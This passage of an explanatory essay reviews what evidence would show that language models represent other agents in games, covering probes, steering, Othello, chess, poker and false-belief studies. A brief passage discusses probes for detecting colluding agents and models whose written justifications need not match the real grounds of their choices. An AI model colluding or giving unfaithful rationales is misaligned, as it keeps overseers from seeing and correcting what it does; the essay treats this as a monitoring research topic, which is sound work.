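# What Would Show That a Language Model Represents Multi-Agent Strategic Dynamics

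## What would count as representing other agents

Large language models are neural networks that learn to predict text and that developers then tune to follow instructions. Many now work as agents that negotiate, bid, trade and play games, often with other agents built on similar models. An agent's best action in these settings usually depends on what the other players want, believe or are about to do. Interpretability researchers, who study the computations inside neural networks, have started to ask whether a model represents those facts about the other players or does well without them.

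The Prisoner's Dilemma is the standard small example. Two players each choose to cooperate or to defect, neither sees the other's choice, and the pair of choices fixes how many points each earns (Player 1's points come first):

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Player 1 defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose a model reads this table and answers "defect". It may have worked out what the other player would do and chosen accordingly, or it may have recognised a famous game. People have written about the Prisoner's Dilemma for more than seventy years, often concluding that a rational player defects in a single round, and a model trained on that writing could repeat the answer without using the numbers. Surface game knowledge means associations with a game's name, wording or usual answer that do not depend on its payoffs or players. A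 strategic variable is a fact about the other agents' payoffs, strategy, beliefs, alliances or equilibrium play that affects which action is best. The question is what evidence would show that a model represents strategic variables, given that surface game knowledge can produce the same answer.

This game is poorly suited to finding such evidence because a rational player of a single round doesn't need to predict what the other player will do. A best response is the action with the highest expected payoff given what the others are expected to do, and a dominant action is a best response whatever the others do. Defecting is dominant here, since it earns 5 rather than 3 against a cooperator and 1 rather than 0 against a defector. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only their own. Mutual defection is the only one in this table, and a player who alone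 switches to cooperating drops from 1 to 0. Because defecting is dominant, even a model that actually computes its answer from the payoffs could defect without representing its opponent.

Raising each player's payoff for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6 fixes this. Cooperating is now the best response to a cooperator (6 against 5), and defecting is still the best response to a defector (1 against 0). If the other player cooperates with probability $p$, cooperating earns $6p$ on average and defecting earns $5p + (1-p) = 4p + 1$, so cooperating is better exactly when $p$ is above one half. A model that plays this altered game well against opponents who cooperate at different rates at least behaves as though it had an estimate of $p$. If the original game is instead repeated for an indefinite number of rounds, the best action also depends on how the other player reacts, because defecting in one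 round may lead them to stop cooperating in later ones.

Researchers have tried to determine from behaviour alone whether a model represents other agents. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) never names the game to the model, omits the story about prisoners, and calls the actions Blue and Yellow. This precaution is sensible, since the survey in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which GPT-3.5, now an old model, showed little grasp of a game's structure and reacted strongly to whether the prompt described a diplomatic relation or a casual friend. But relabelling a game doesn't change its payoffs, and a model could still recognise the game from their order.

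*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that models reason in repeated Prisoner's Dilemma tournaments rather than recite memorised answers. It reports that they do well against unfamiliar, partly random opponents, that different models play in different styles, and that their written rationales adapt to the opponent. The results against unfamiliar opponents are the strongest evidence, because a model can't have memorised replies to a player that no text describes. But copying the other player's last move also scores well against a wide range of opponents, and it requires no model of any of them. The differences in style could come from habits rather than strategic reasoning, and the rationales may imitate similar text, which is common in the training data.

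### Looking inside the model

While a language model processes or generates text, each of its layers computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for each word or part of a word. For example, when a model has processed the full description of a game and is about to output its action, the activations at the last word consist of several thousand numbers per layer. Anything the model has computed about the opponent can affect its answer only through these activations.

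A linear probe is a linear model that a researcher trains to predict a variable from a language model's activations. To build one for the altered game, she would run a few thousand games against opponents whose tendency to cooperate she has set, saving the activations just before each answer. She would then fit a weighted sum of the activations to predict that tendency and test it on held-out games. For a verbal probe, she would ask the language model how likely the opponent is to cooperate.

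Steering, unlike either kind of probe, changes the model's activations. The researcher adds a vector to them, or fixes their component along one direction, and checks whether the model's behaviour changes. For example, she might add the probe's weights to push the activations toward "this opponent cooperates", then count how often the model cooperates.

An interchange intervention copies part of the activations from one prompt into the run of another and checks whether the output changes as a hypothesis predicts. Take two prompts for the altered game, one in which the opponent has cooperated in nine rounds out of ten and one in which it has cooperated in one. If the copied part holds the opponent's tendency, then moving it from the first prompt into the second should make the model cooperate, although the history in front of it is full of defections. (A flexible enough search for the part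 to copy can produce such a result by itself, so a success needs checks of its own.)

The usual measure of a detector's performance is AUROC, the probability that it scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Suppose a probe assigns a suspicion score to transcripts from colluding agents and from honest ones. An AUROC of 0.9 means that if we draw one transcript of each kind at random, the colluding one gets the higher score nine times in ten. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1.0.

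An overseer who reads only what agents write could miss whom an agent is counting on and what it expects them to do. With people, an economist can pay for honest answers. For example, someone who prefers a dollar if it rains to a dollar if it snows shows that they think rain is more likely. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, point out that a language model cannot receive the dollar, but researchers have complete access to its internal numbers, which they never have with people. They also describe a model that interviews job candidates and writes plausible justifications that need not match the grounds of its recommendations. A result from games suggests that this risk is real. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, compared linear and verbal probes on five hidden facts about games, and the linear probes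 were more accurate for four of them.

### What philosophers ask of a representation

Machine-learning papers often use "representation" for any activation. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, uses a stronger sense, in which a representation helps explain why a system succeeds or fails at a task. She takes three criteria from the philosophy of cognitive science and turns each into a test.

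Her criterion of information asks that the activations carry information about the property. Write $Z$ for the property and $h$ for the activations. The information that they share is

$$I(Z;h) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid h),$$

the uncertainty about $Z$ before anyone looks at the activations minus the uncertainty that remains afterwards. A probe's expected error (its cross-entropy loss) cannot be smaller than the remaining uncertainty, so a good probe puts a floor under the shared information. If an opponent is equally likely to be of two types, $H(Z)$ is 1 bit, and a probe with an average loss of 0.4 bits on unseen games shows that the activations carry at least 0.6.

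A system meets the criterion of use if it draws on that information for its task. Harding tests this with an intervention that reduces the information about $Z$ and leaves information about other properties roughly unchanged. Performance should then get worse "in an expected way". For example, suppose a model has to continue "the man with the children", and an intervention erases whether the subject is singular. If the model's 99% confidence in "is" turns into an even split between "is" and "are", the result supports the claim that the model uses this information. A switch to "was" would not support it, because the intervention would have disrupted something other than number.

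Harding's last criterion is misrepresentation. The activations must be able to get the property wrong, and correcting them should then improve the output. *Representation in large language models* (2025) drops this criterion, on the ground that representation and misrepresentation alone explain neither success nor failure, and also avoids tying representation to a particular task. For games, Harding's version looks more useful, because it is easy to set up cases where the evidence misleads the model. An opponent who cooperates 70% of the time will defect in both of the first two rounds in about one game in eleven. A model that estimates the opponent's tendency should then get it wrong and play the best response to the wrong estimate, whereas a memorised answer to the game would not change.

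Herrmann and Levinstein ask a narrower question: when does an internal state count as a belief? They give four criteria, each of which can be met to a greater or lesser degree. Accuracy means that the decoded beliefs are mostly true on questions where the model should know the answer. Coherence means that the decoded beliefs fit together logically and do not change when someone rephrases a sentence. Uniformity means that one decoding method works across subjects, so a probe trained on sentences about cities also works on sentences about numbers. Use is close to Harding's criterion of the same name.

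Some philosophers accept a weaker standard. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) describes a long tradition that explains representation in terms of carrying information. On this view, a successful probe bears directly on whether a model represents something. The essay's example is Othello-GPT, a network that plays the board game Othello. A probe can recover the state of each square from the network's activations. But this standard is too weak a test of whether a model represents other agents. A written history in which an opponent defected nine times out of ten carries information about the opponent, but it doesn't represent anyone's strategy in the sense that matters here. Activations that merely store the history would carry just as much information.

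Other sceptics object that "belief" is too strong a word for a language model, which they say knows nothing because it only predicts the next word. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses what a system was trained to do with how it does it. They compare language models to humans, who came to track the truth even though evolution selected them for reproduction. They allow that language models may still have no beliefs. Sobotka and colleagues reply more modestly that they use "belief" in the game-theoretic sense, which need not match the philosopher's. In this sense, a belief is a probability distribution over hidden variables of the game, such as the opponent's strategy or private card. Because the experimenter sets these variables and knows their true values, Sobotka and colleagues use accuracy as their main criterion.

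That reply works, but it makes a "belief" just an estimate that a linear probe can recover, whether or not the model uses it. One of Herrmann and Levinstein's problems also remains even when the true values are known, because a probe can be accurate by tracking something that merely correlates with its target. The word "belief" is harmless as long as nobody treats decoding an estimate as proof that the model acts on it.

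### Four requirements

For strategic variables, these standards come down to four requirements:

1. A probe decodes the variable from the activations better than a comparable predictor does from the raw contents of the prompt.
2. The decoding survives changes of names, labels and wording.
3. Changing the representation changes the action as a change in the variable itself would.
4. The representation has the right structure: a belief updates on evidence, a belief about a belief nests, and an alliance or an equilibrium relates agents to one another.

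Probes need to be compared with predictions from the raw contents of the prompt because the prompt already contains so much of the game. Sobotka and colleagues trained a linear predictor directly on the observable facts of their two-player games and compared it with their probe. The predictor came close to the probe for the opponent's strategy, as one would expect when the strategy is nearly the share of rounds in which the opponent chose each action. It stayed near chance for the Nash equilibrium and the opponent's type, so the activations held something about these that no weighted sum of the observations supplies. This is decent evidence of computation, but a linear predictor is a fairly weak baseline. Even a network with random weights combines its inputs in nonlinear ways, and a probe might find an equilibrium in the result. (Control tasks, which train the same probe on arbitrary labels,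 check how much the probe can learn by itself.) Even if the model did compute a variable, later layers may not use it.

Probes can fail badly when the wording changes. Herrmann and Levinstein describe probes that seemed to detect whether a model held a statement to be true. When they added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. The probes had found something that correlated with truth only in the original sentences. The equivalent changes to a game are to swap the action labels, list the players in another order, or retell the payoffs as a story about two firms that set prices. The reverse test, which is at least as informative, keeps every word the same, raises the payoff for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6, and checks whether the decoded equilibria change accordingly. Without that test, a probe that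 decodes "defect" in every version may only show that the model recognises a Prisoner's Dilemma from the order of its payoffs. That is more abstract than recognising the wording, but it still involves no thought about the opponent. A stable decoding also does not show that the model acts on what the probe decodes.

The requirement about action is the most demanding because it specifies when behaviour should stay the same as well as when it should change. Suppose a researcher finds a direction in the activations that is thought to represent "the other player will cooperate". Steering along it should make the model cooperate in the altered game, where the best response depends on the other player, but should have no effect in a single round of the original game, where defecting is dominant. A vector that raises cooperation in both games more likely represents friendliness or the word "cooperate".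 This test applies Harding's "in an expected way" to strategic behaviour, and steering results are hard to interpret without a case where behaviour should stay the same.

Even a steering intervention that passes in both games shows only that the model can act on an estimate that someone else inserted. Decoding is needed to determine whether the model forms such an estimate from the evidence it is given. A weak steering effect is also ambiguous. Sobotka and colleagues note that the model may be making poor use of an accurate estimate, or the probe's direction may be one component of a richer representation that drives the choice.

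Structure takes a different form for each kind of variable. For a belief about an opponent's type it is Bayes' rule. If type 1 plays action $a$ with probability $\pi_1(a)$ and type 2 plays it with probability $\pi_2(a)$, then seeing $a$ should shift the log-odds between the types by

$$\log \frac{\pi_1(a)}{\pi_2(a)}.$$

Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether beliefs in language models must change sensibly over time. Repeated games make such changes easy to test, since evidence arrives one round at a time. In one of Sobotka and colleagues' prompts, the first type plays A with probability 0.28 and the second with probability 0.63. A player who starts at even odds should lower the probability of the first type to about 31% after seeing a single A, or raise it to about 66% after a single B.

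To represent a second-order belief, meaning a belief about what another agent believes about a third party or about oneself, a model has to nest one agent's belief inside another's. If Anna expects Ben to cooperate and Ben secretly changes his mind, the model's representation of Ben's plan should change while its representation of Anna's expectation stays the same. A coalition is a subset of agents who act together for a shared end, so representing one requires encoding who is colluding with whom, not just that somebody is colluding. An equilibrium ties each player's strategy to everyone else's payoffs, so changing only the other player's payoffs can change what the model itself should do.

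*Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) gives a behavioural counterpart to much of this. It attributes functional theory of mind to an agent when its behaviour is consistent with holding models of what other agents know and want, updating them on what it observes, and using them to decide. This criterion is weak because behaviour can be consistent with such models when none exist. Structure inside the network can also look right without representing other agents. A running count of how often the word "Blue" has appeared updates on evidence, and tracking the grammar of "Anna thinks that Ben thinks" produces nesting. Herrmann and Levinstein encountered the same problem with a method that searched for truth using logical coherence alone. What most Westerners believe can be about as coherent as what is true, so the method could not distinguish the two.

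## A model trained on poker hands: knowledge of the game, not of the players

Training a small network only on records of play, with no commentary or rules, ensures that it hasn't read about the game. Kamel, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) did this with poker in *Emergent World Beliefs* and report that the network's activations correlate with "theoretical belief states". That would be a step toward representing other players, because the hidden information in poker is mostly the other players' cards. The experiment follows earlier ones on Othello and chess, which used controls that it lacks.

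### Othello and the state of the board

In Othello, two players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares, and each move flips the opposing discs that it encloses. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer network, Othello-GPT, to continue lists of moves. They trained it on 20 million games of random legal moves, without giving it the board or the rules. Its top prediction was illegal in only 0.01% of cases. Memorised games can't explain this, because when Li and colleagues removed every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, the retrained network still made illegal predictions in only 0.02% of cases.

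The list of moves doesn't state which squares are black, white or empty at a given point, so finding out requires working through all the flips. A two-layer probe, which is a small neural network instead of a single weighted sum, recovered the squares from Othello-GPT's activations with an error of 1.7%, compared with about 26% for a network with random weights. Linear probes did poorly until Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, trained them to predict "mine", "yours" or "empty" instead of colours. Their accuracy then reached 99.6%.

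Both teams also showed that the network uses this information. Li and colleagues altered the activations until the probe reported a different state for one square, then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the edited board. The average number of wrong or missing moves fell from 2.68 to 0.12, and to 0.06 for edited boards that no legal game can reach. Nanda and colleagues reduced the average to 0.10 just by adding a vector to the activations. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and decoded the board layout from all of them.

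Whether a disc is "mine" or "yours" follows from its colour and whose turn it is, so these labels don't describe the players. Nobody in the random games was trying to win, so there was no strategy for Othello-GPT to represent.

Even the network's representation of the board explains only part of its behavior. Nanda and colleagues found that, late in the game, the network often computed the legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where the full board became decodable, which suggests that it used shortcuts. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) fine-tuned Othello models on small new tasks and found that they made little use of the board in those tasks, although nearly all their moves in Othello had been legal. A network could likewise represent an opponent's strategy in one game and not use it in the next.

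### A chess player's skill

In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained networks on 16 million games from the chess website Lichess, written as plain strings of characters. The players were trying to win and varied in skill. Using a linear probe, he correctly decoded 99.6% of the board's squares from the larger network, against 74.7% from an untrained network. When he deleted a piece from the board represented in the larger network's activations, 92% of its moves were legal on the edited board, compared with about 41% without the edit.

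Karvonen also decoded the skill of the player with the white pieces, which chess measures with a numerical Elo rating. A probe that estimated the exact rating was off by 150 points on average, but a probe on an untrained network was off by only 215, because most players in the data had similar ratings. He therefore tried an easier task with a clearer baseline, classifying players as below 1550 or above 2050. The probe on the trained network was right 90.5% of the time, against 69.3% for the untrained network. If the two groups were equally large, the probe on the untrained network had nearly half the other probe's advantage over a coin flip.

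Skill is the first variable in this line of work that describes a player rather than the board. Two games can reach the same position with a beginner playing White in one and a master in the other. The position alone therefore doesn't determine White's skill, and a network has to estimate it from the moves that led there.

The network also uses something like this estimate. Karvonen averaged the activations over 2,000 high-skill games, subtracted the average over 2,000 low-skill games, and added the difference to the network's activations while it played against a weak setting of the chess engine Stockfish. In games that started with 20 random moves, this raised its win rate from 16.7% to 43.2%. The skill probe had labelled 99.4% of such openings as low-skill play, so the network may have been predicting a weak player's moves until the added vector raised its estimate of the player's skill.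 From the normal starting position, adding the vector raised the win rate only from 69.6% to 72.3%, while subtracting it cut the rate to 11.9%.

This is decent evidence that the network represents skill, but skill is neither an incentive nor a belief. In an ordinary game both players want to win, whatever their ratings, and we can't infer from a player's rating what they expect their opponent to do. The network may only be continuing a record full of mistakes with more mistakes, as a language model continues badly spelled text with more bad spelling.

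It's also unclear whether the network keeps separate estimates of the two players' skill. Karvonen added the vector at every character of the record, which covers both players' moves. The estimate that matters for strategy would be the opponent's, since a beginner may fall for a trap that a master would spot. One test would be to change only that estimate and check whether the network starts setting traps.

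Later work on skill in chess networks leaves this open. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) studied Maia-2, a network that predicts human moves and takes both players' ratings as inputs. The study always set the two ratings equal, so its results can't separate the opponent's skill from the player's own. Probes for 172 chess concepts, such as threats to particular pieces, were about 96% accurate at every rating. In positions where Maia-2 blunders at low ratings but finds the best move at high ones, retraining only the final layer raised its accuracy in the lowest rating band from 14.4% to 82.8%. At low ratings, the network apparently has the same knowledge of the board but uses it differently.

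Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, found that raising the rating given to Maia-3, a related network, shifts the computation behind a move toward later layers. Both networks receive the rating as an input, so neither study shows a network inferring a player's skill.

### Equity and belief states

Unlike chess players, who can see the whole board, poker players have to act on guesses about each other's cards. A hand's equity is its chance of winning, given what its holder can observe. A belief state assigns a probability to every possible arrangement of the hidden facts, given the same observations.

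Suppose the deck has only three cards, a jack, a queen and a king, and the higher card wins. You hold the queen, so your opponent has the jack or the king with equal probability, and your equity is one half. The opponent now bets. Everyone bets with a king, but only some people bet with a jack, which is a bluff. Your equity after the bet depends on what kind of opponent you have:

| Opponent | Equity before the bet | Equity after the bet |
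|---|---|---|
| Never bluffs | 1/2 | 0 |
| Always bluffs with a jack | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Either kind, equally likely | 1/2 | 1/3 |

In the last row, you start with four equally likely combinations of card and opponent. The bet rules out a jack held by someone who never bluffs. Three combinations remain, and you win in one of them. The bet also makes the opponent more likely to be the bluffer, who appears in two of the three.

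To get the numbers in the last column, you need to know or estimate how the opponent plays. Someone who only counted cards would still say one half after the bet. So a network whose activations encode equity may represent a lot about the cards but nothing about the players, depending on which kind of equity it is.

Equity is also a simple function of the belief state. Write $b(s)$ for the probability of a hidden arrangement $s$, and let $w(s)$ be 1 if you win in that arrangement and 0 if you lose. Then

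$$\text{equity} = \sum_s b(s)\,w(s),$$

which is a weighted sum. Kamel and colleagues prove a general version of this: under a fixed way of playing, the probability of any future event is linear in the belief state. If a network stores its belief state linearly, a linear probe should therefore be able to read off the equity. They had reason to hope for this, since Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, had found linearly decodable belief states in networks trained on sequences from processes with hidden states. But the proof is about an ideal belief state, and it doesn't show that a network trained on poker has one.

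### The poker network

Kamel and colleagues had six programmed agents play over two million hands of no-limit Texas hold'em. Each player has two private cards, shares up to five cards on the table with the others, and bets between deals. The researchers wrote each hand as text, with short codes for the cards and actions, and trained a network the size of the smallest GPT-2 (87 million parameters) to fill in removed tokens.

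They first probed for hand rank, the category that a player's cards form with those on the table, such as a pair or three of a kind. A linear probe was about 80% accurate and a two-layer probe about 98%. They capped the number of examples of common ranks so that a probe could not do well by always guessing "high card". Straights and flushes were too rare to test.

Kamel and colleagues then hid everyone's private cards except player one's and trained a two-layer probe to predict player one's equity, as estimated by simulation. The predictions correlated with the simulated values at 0.59, so they account for about a third of the variance. Kamel and colleagues don't say whether the simulations take the opponents' bets into account. If the simulations deal the opponents random cards, the target is the card-counter's equity, and even a perfect probe would not be evidence that the model represents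 the players.

Both results have a more basic problem, which is that the information was strongest in the earliest layers and faded later. Kamel and colleagues suggest that later layers discard whatever doesn't help to predict the next token. This may be right, but a simpler explanation is that the early activations still carry the cards nearly unchanged from the text, and the two-layer probe works out the hand rank itself. In Othello-GPT, by contrast, the two-layer probe's error fell from 11.3% after the first layer to 1.7% after the seventh, as one would expect if the network were computing the board step by step.

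Two controls would help distinguish these explanations. If the same probe reached 98% on a network with random weights, or predicted equity equally well from a plain list of the visible cards and bets, its success would not depend on anything the network had learned. Kamel and colleagues report neither control. An untrained network could do quite well here, since spotting a pair among seven cards is much easier than working through thirty moves of Othello.

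Their own theory also calls for a linear probe of equity, and they report only the two-layer one. (They do report that two-dimensional plots of the activations look like the triangles that Shai and colleagues found for belief states, but three overlapping clusters of hands would also look like a triangle.)

An appendix describes further experiments, including linear probes for an opponent's range (the hands the opponent might hold and how likely each is) and edits along the probes' directions to see whether the betting changes. The paper gives no results from either, so it's unknown whether the network uses the equity that the probe decodes or whether it has beliefs about what any opponent holds.

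In *IRumAI*, Mohan (2026) went further on this last question with a network trained to play Indian Rummy, a game in which players collect sets and sequences of cards. The network isn't a language model. Mohan trained a linear probe to predict which 13 cards the opponent holds and compared it with a card-counting baseline that gives every unseen card the same probability. The probe's AUROC was 0.744, compared with 0.710 for the baseline. Its 13 top-scored cards included 47.2% of the opponent's hand on average, compared with 37.3% for the baseline.

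This is the right kind of comparison, but the baseline is too weak. Players often pick up cards from the open pile in full view, and the baseline, as Mohan describes it, treats such a card like any other that could be in the opponent's hand. The network's input marks these cards explicitly. Much of the probe's advantage could come from reading those marks, with no inference about what the opponent is collecting. A linear predictor trained on the raw input would settle this. (Sobotka and colleagues probed general-purpose language models for an opponent's secret card in a small poker game.)

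### The playing styles that nobody probed

Each agent in Kamel and colleagues' data has seven randomly drawn settings, including how often it bluffs, how willing it is to call and how much it tends to raise. These settings are part of the agent's strategy because they determine how it turns its cards into bets. The researchers know their exact values, so the settings would make good targets for a probe, but the paper doesn't report probing for them.

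The paper's closest test of whether the model represents the players is a probe that predicts a player's action when the token for that action is missing. Linear and two-layer probes both got about 80% right. Some of these actions follow from the format of the record, such as showing one's cards at the end of a hand, and the paper doesn't compare the probes with always guessing the most common action. Even a much better score wouldn't show that the model distinguishes a bluffer from a cautious player, because an average player's habits may be enough to predict most actions.

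A probe for style might also fail even if the network can infer styles, because the agents get new styles at the start of every hand and a single hand reveals little about anyone's style. In the three-card game, one bet raised the probability of a bluffer only from one half to two thirds.

*AlphaExploitem* (Murgoci, Spaan and Oren, 2026) shows how much earlier hands can matter. Its poker agent, also not a language model, was trained with a component that processes all previous hands against the same opponent. Against opponents with exploitable habits, the agent won roughly twice as much per hand as it did with that history masked. A network trained only on single hands against strangers benefits far less from representing players' styles, so failing to find such representations in Kamel and colleagues' network would tell us little about whether a network trained on long sessions against the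 same people has them.

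## Beliefs about beliefs: characters in stories and depth of reasoning in games

The networks trained on Othello, chess and poker gave evidence about representations of the game state and a player's skill, but none about representations of a player's beliefs. To test whether children can attribute beliefs to others, psychologists tell them a story in which a character misses an important event. Researchers have given similar stories to language models and looked for representations of the characters' beliefs in the models' activations. For games, the evidence on beliefs about beliefs comes mostly from the moves models choose and the reasoning they write out.

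### A false-belief story

One story in the test set BigToM is about a barista named Noor, who wants to make a cappuccino and fills a pitcher with oat milk. A coworker then swaps the oat milk for almond milk. In one version Noor sees the swap, and in the other she doesn't. The language model reads the story and then a statement about the milk. One probe tries to decode whether the statement is true from Noor's point of view, and another whether it is true for an observer who knows everything that happened:

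| | "The pitcher contains oat milk" | "The pitcher contains almond milk" |
|---|---|---|
| Noor saw the swap | Noor: false; observer: false | Noor: true; observer: true |
| Noor missed the swap | Noor: true; observer: false | Noor: false; observer: true |

In stories where Noor sees the swap, her belief always matches the observer's, so only stories where she misses it can show whether a model distinguishes her belief from the truth.

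Zhu and colleagues (2024) linearly decoded both points of view from models such as Mistral-7B-Instruct. They also improved the models' answers to questions about beliefs by shifting the activations of selected attention heads (the parts of a layer that copy information from earlier words to later ones). But they studied only fine-tuned models of a single size, and they did not control for what the probe might learn by itself. *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations* (Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2024) extended their result.

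Bortoletto and colleagues probed 12 models from two older families, Pythia and Llama-2. Probes could usually decode the observer's point of view from the first layers, but the character's only from the middle ones. This order makes sense because the observer's verdict depends only on the milk and the statement, while Noor's also depends on what she saw. Probe accuracy rose with model size and, especially for small models, with fine-tuning.

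As a control, Bortoletto and colleagues trained the same probes, which have up to 16,385 parameters, on shuffled labels, and accuracy fell to chance. Probes limited to a few main directions of variation in the activations kept most of their accuracy. These controls show that the probes found real information in the activations, but not that the information represents a belief. A probe that detected only a phrase like "does not notice" would also fall to chance when trained on shuffled labels.

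The table supports a better argument. If all four cases are equally common, neither the statement nor whether Noor saw the swap predicts her verdict by itself, and no weighted sum of the two facts gets all four cases right. A linear probe that gets all four right must therefore be using activations in which the network has already combined the two facts.

The decoding partly failed the requirement that it survive changes of wording. Bortoletto and colleagues added one of four things to the statement: ten random tokens, an irrelevant statement from another story, a note that the statement referred to the end of the story, or an explicit mention of what the character believed at first. None of these changes what the character believes at the end, yet some of them reduced the probes' accuracy for the character's point of view.

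Bortoletto and colleagues also computed a general "belief vector", the average difference in activations between positive and negative examples. Adding it improved the models' answers on several tasks. But because the same vector helps across stories, it can't contain Noor's specific belief about the milk. It may just make the model give more weight to what characters saw.

*From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) reports similar decoding in LLaVA-Next-Video, a model that also processes images and video. It trained a separate linear probe on every attention head and found many heads from which it could accurately decode the protagonist's belief.

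### How a model looks up a belief

A probe shows that a belief can be decoded, but not how the model arrives at it. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) identifies the mechanism for very simple stories, mainly in Llama-3-70B-Instruct. In a typical story, Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee, and neither can see what the other does. The model answers "coffee" when asked what Carla believes the cup contains, and "unknown" when asked what Bob believes it contains.

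The mechanism that they propose for the first question has four steps:

1. As the model processes the story, it marks each character, container and drink as the first or second of its kind.
2. At the word "coffee", it stores the marks of the character and container that belong with that drink (second character, second container).
3. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, the model carries copies of their marks to the last token of the prompt. Attention matches these copies with the marks stored at "coffee" and brings back "second drink".
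4. The model then uses "second drink" to look back again and fetch the word "coffee" itself.

Prakash and colleagues call each of these retrievals a lookback. They tested the last step with an interchange intervention. In a second story, Carla comes first and fills the cup with tea, so the correct answer is "tea" and the model should reach it through "first drink". The researchers copied the activations at the last token from this story into the model's run on the original. When they copied a layer after the 56th, the answer changed from "coffee" to "tea" in all 80 cases, because the model had already retrieved the word. When they copied a layer between the 34th and the 52nd, the answer became "beer", the first drink in the original story, as the lookback account predicts.

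"Beer" isn't the right answer to either prompt, so the intervention can't have carried over a finished answer. It must have carried over an instruction about where to look. This is a much stronger result than a steering vector that raises accuracy, because the hypothesis predicted which wrong answer the model would give.

This mechanism may not be about beliefs. When the characters can't see each other, "What does Carla believe the cup contains?" has the same answer as "What did Carla put in the cup?", so a model could use the same lookup for both. Stories that say "Bob can observe Carla's actions" are more relevant. In these, the model creates another mark at that sentence and retrieves it while processing the question, to add what Carla did to what Bob knows. When the researchers copied the activations for that sentence from a story where Bob could observe Carla to one where he couldn't,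 the answer changed from "unknown" to the drink, but only up to about layer 23. Copying the activations of the question and answer tokens worked only after layer 31. Between those layers, the researchers had to copy both, as we would expect if the model was matching a mark at one place with a mark at the other.

Even in these stories, each container is filled only once, so the characters are ignorant of its contents rather than mistaken about them. But Prakash and colleagues report that the mechanism generalises to BigToM, where characters like Noor hold false beliefs.

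The lookbacks also suggest that a probe can fail because it is applied too early. If the model computes Bob's belief only when asked about Bob, a probe at the end of the story may find nothing to decode, even though the model can answer correctly. Similarly, a model playing a repeated game could keep an indexed record of its opponent's moves and form an estimate only when it has to act. The safest place to probe is therefore just before the action.

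In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) studied prompts that contain a belief and a conflicting fact, such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." They searched for small subspaces of the activations where swapping the contents between prompts changes the answer. One of these, the value slot, holds the colour. Replacing its contents changed answers about reality almost as strongly as answers about Anna's belief, so the slot doesn't mark a colour as believed or real. A separate component at the end of the question, the router, selects whether the model reports the believed colour or the real one. When Steele and colleagues copied the router's contents from a prompt about a different object in a different colour, the model switched from the cup's real colour to the colour Anna believed it was, and never to the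 colour in the other prompt.

Steele and colleagues tested whether the model normally uses the router by removing the router's component from ordinary runs without copying anything in. In OLMo-2-7B, accuracy on questions about beliefs fell from 95.6% to zero, while removing a random component of the same size had almost no effect.

One of their controls shows how a probe can mislead. At the word for the colour, a linear probe could tell perfectly whether the colour came from the belief or from reality, in every layer from the first to the 28th, but the slot that controls the answer at that word does not encode this difference. A researcher who used only the probe would probably have looked for the separation between belief and reality in the wrong place.

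### Second-order beliefs

The beliefs so far have been about milk, drinks or cups, whereas a second-order belief is about what someone else believes. Suppose Noor watches the swap through a window and her coworker doesn't notice her. Both now know the pitcher contains almond milk, but the coworker thinks Noor thinks it contains oat milk. The answer to "What does the coworker think Noor thinks is in the pitcher?" is oat milk, which differs from the truth and from what either of them believes about the milk.

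Steele and colleagues have preliminary evidence on how models handle questions about nested beliefs. In one model, the answer to a question of the form "Anna thinks Ben thinks the cup is" came from the same value slot as an ordinary belief. In another, a base model with 14 billion parameters, nested questions used a separate router. This is roughly what one would expect if the model distinguishes Anna's view of Ben's belief from Ben's belief, but the router could also be detecting that "thinks" occurs twice. Steele and colleagues showed that the ordinary belief router still works when "believes" is replaced with "reckons" or "is convinced". The nested router would need a similar test in more than one model.

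*Beliefs in feedback* (2026) studied a transformer (the type of network behind today's language models) that tracks two interacting agents. The network kept its beliefs about each agent in a separate subspace. Replacing its belief about one agent closed about 98% of the gap between its original predictions and those Bayes' rule requires for the new belief. Representing the agents separately is necessary for a nested belief but not sufficient, because a nested belief also requires an estimate of what one agent believes about the other.

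Behavioural tests of nested beliefs turn out to be much easier than they look. You, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Belief Nesting*, consider questions such as "Where does Amy think Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is?" If all four watched together as someone last moved the cake, the answer is simply where it went. To measure this, they split a question into its successive openings (what Amy thinks, what Amy thinks Ben thinks, and so on) and find the latest event that settles each one. If $s_j$ is the event that settles the $j$-th opening of a question with $k$ layers, then its effective order is

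$$r = |\{s_1, \ldots, s_k\}|,$$

the number of different events involved. For the cake, $k$ is 4 but $r$ is only 1.

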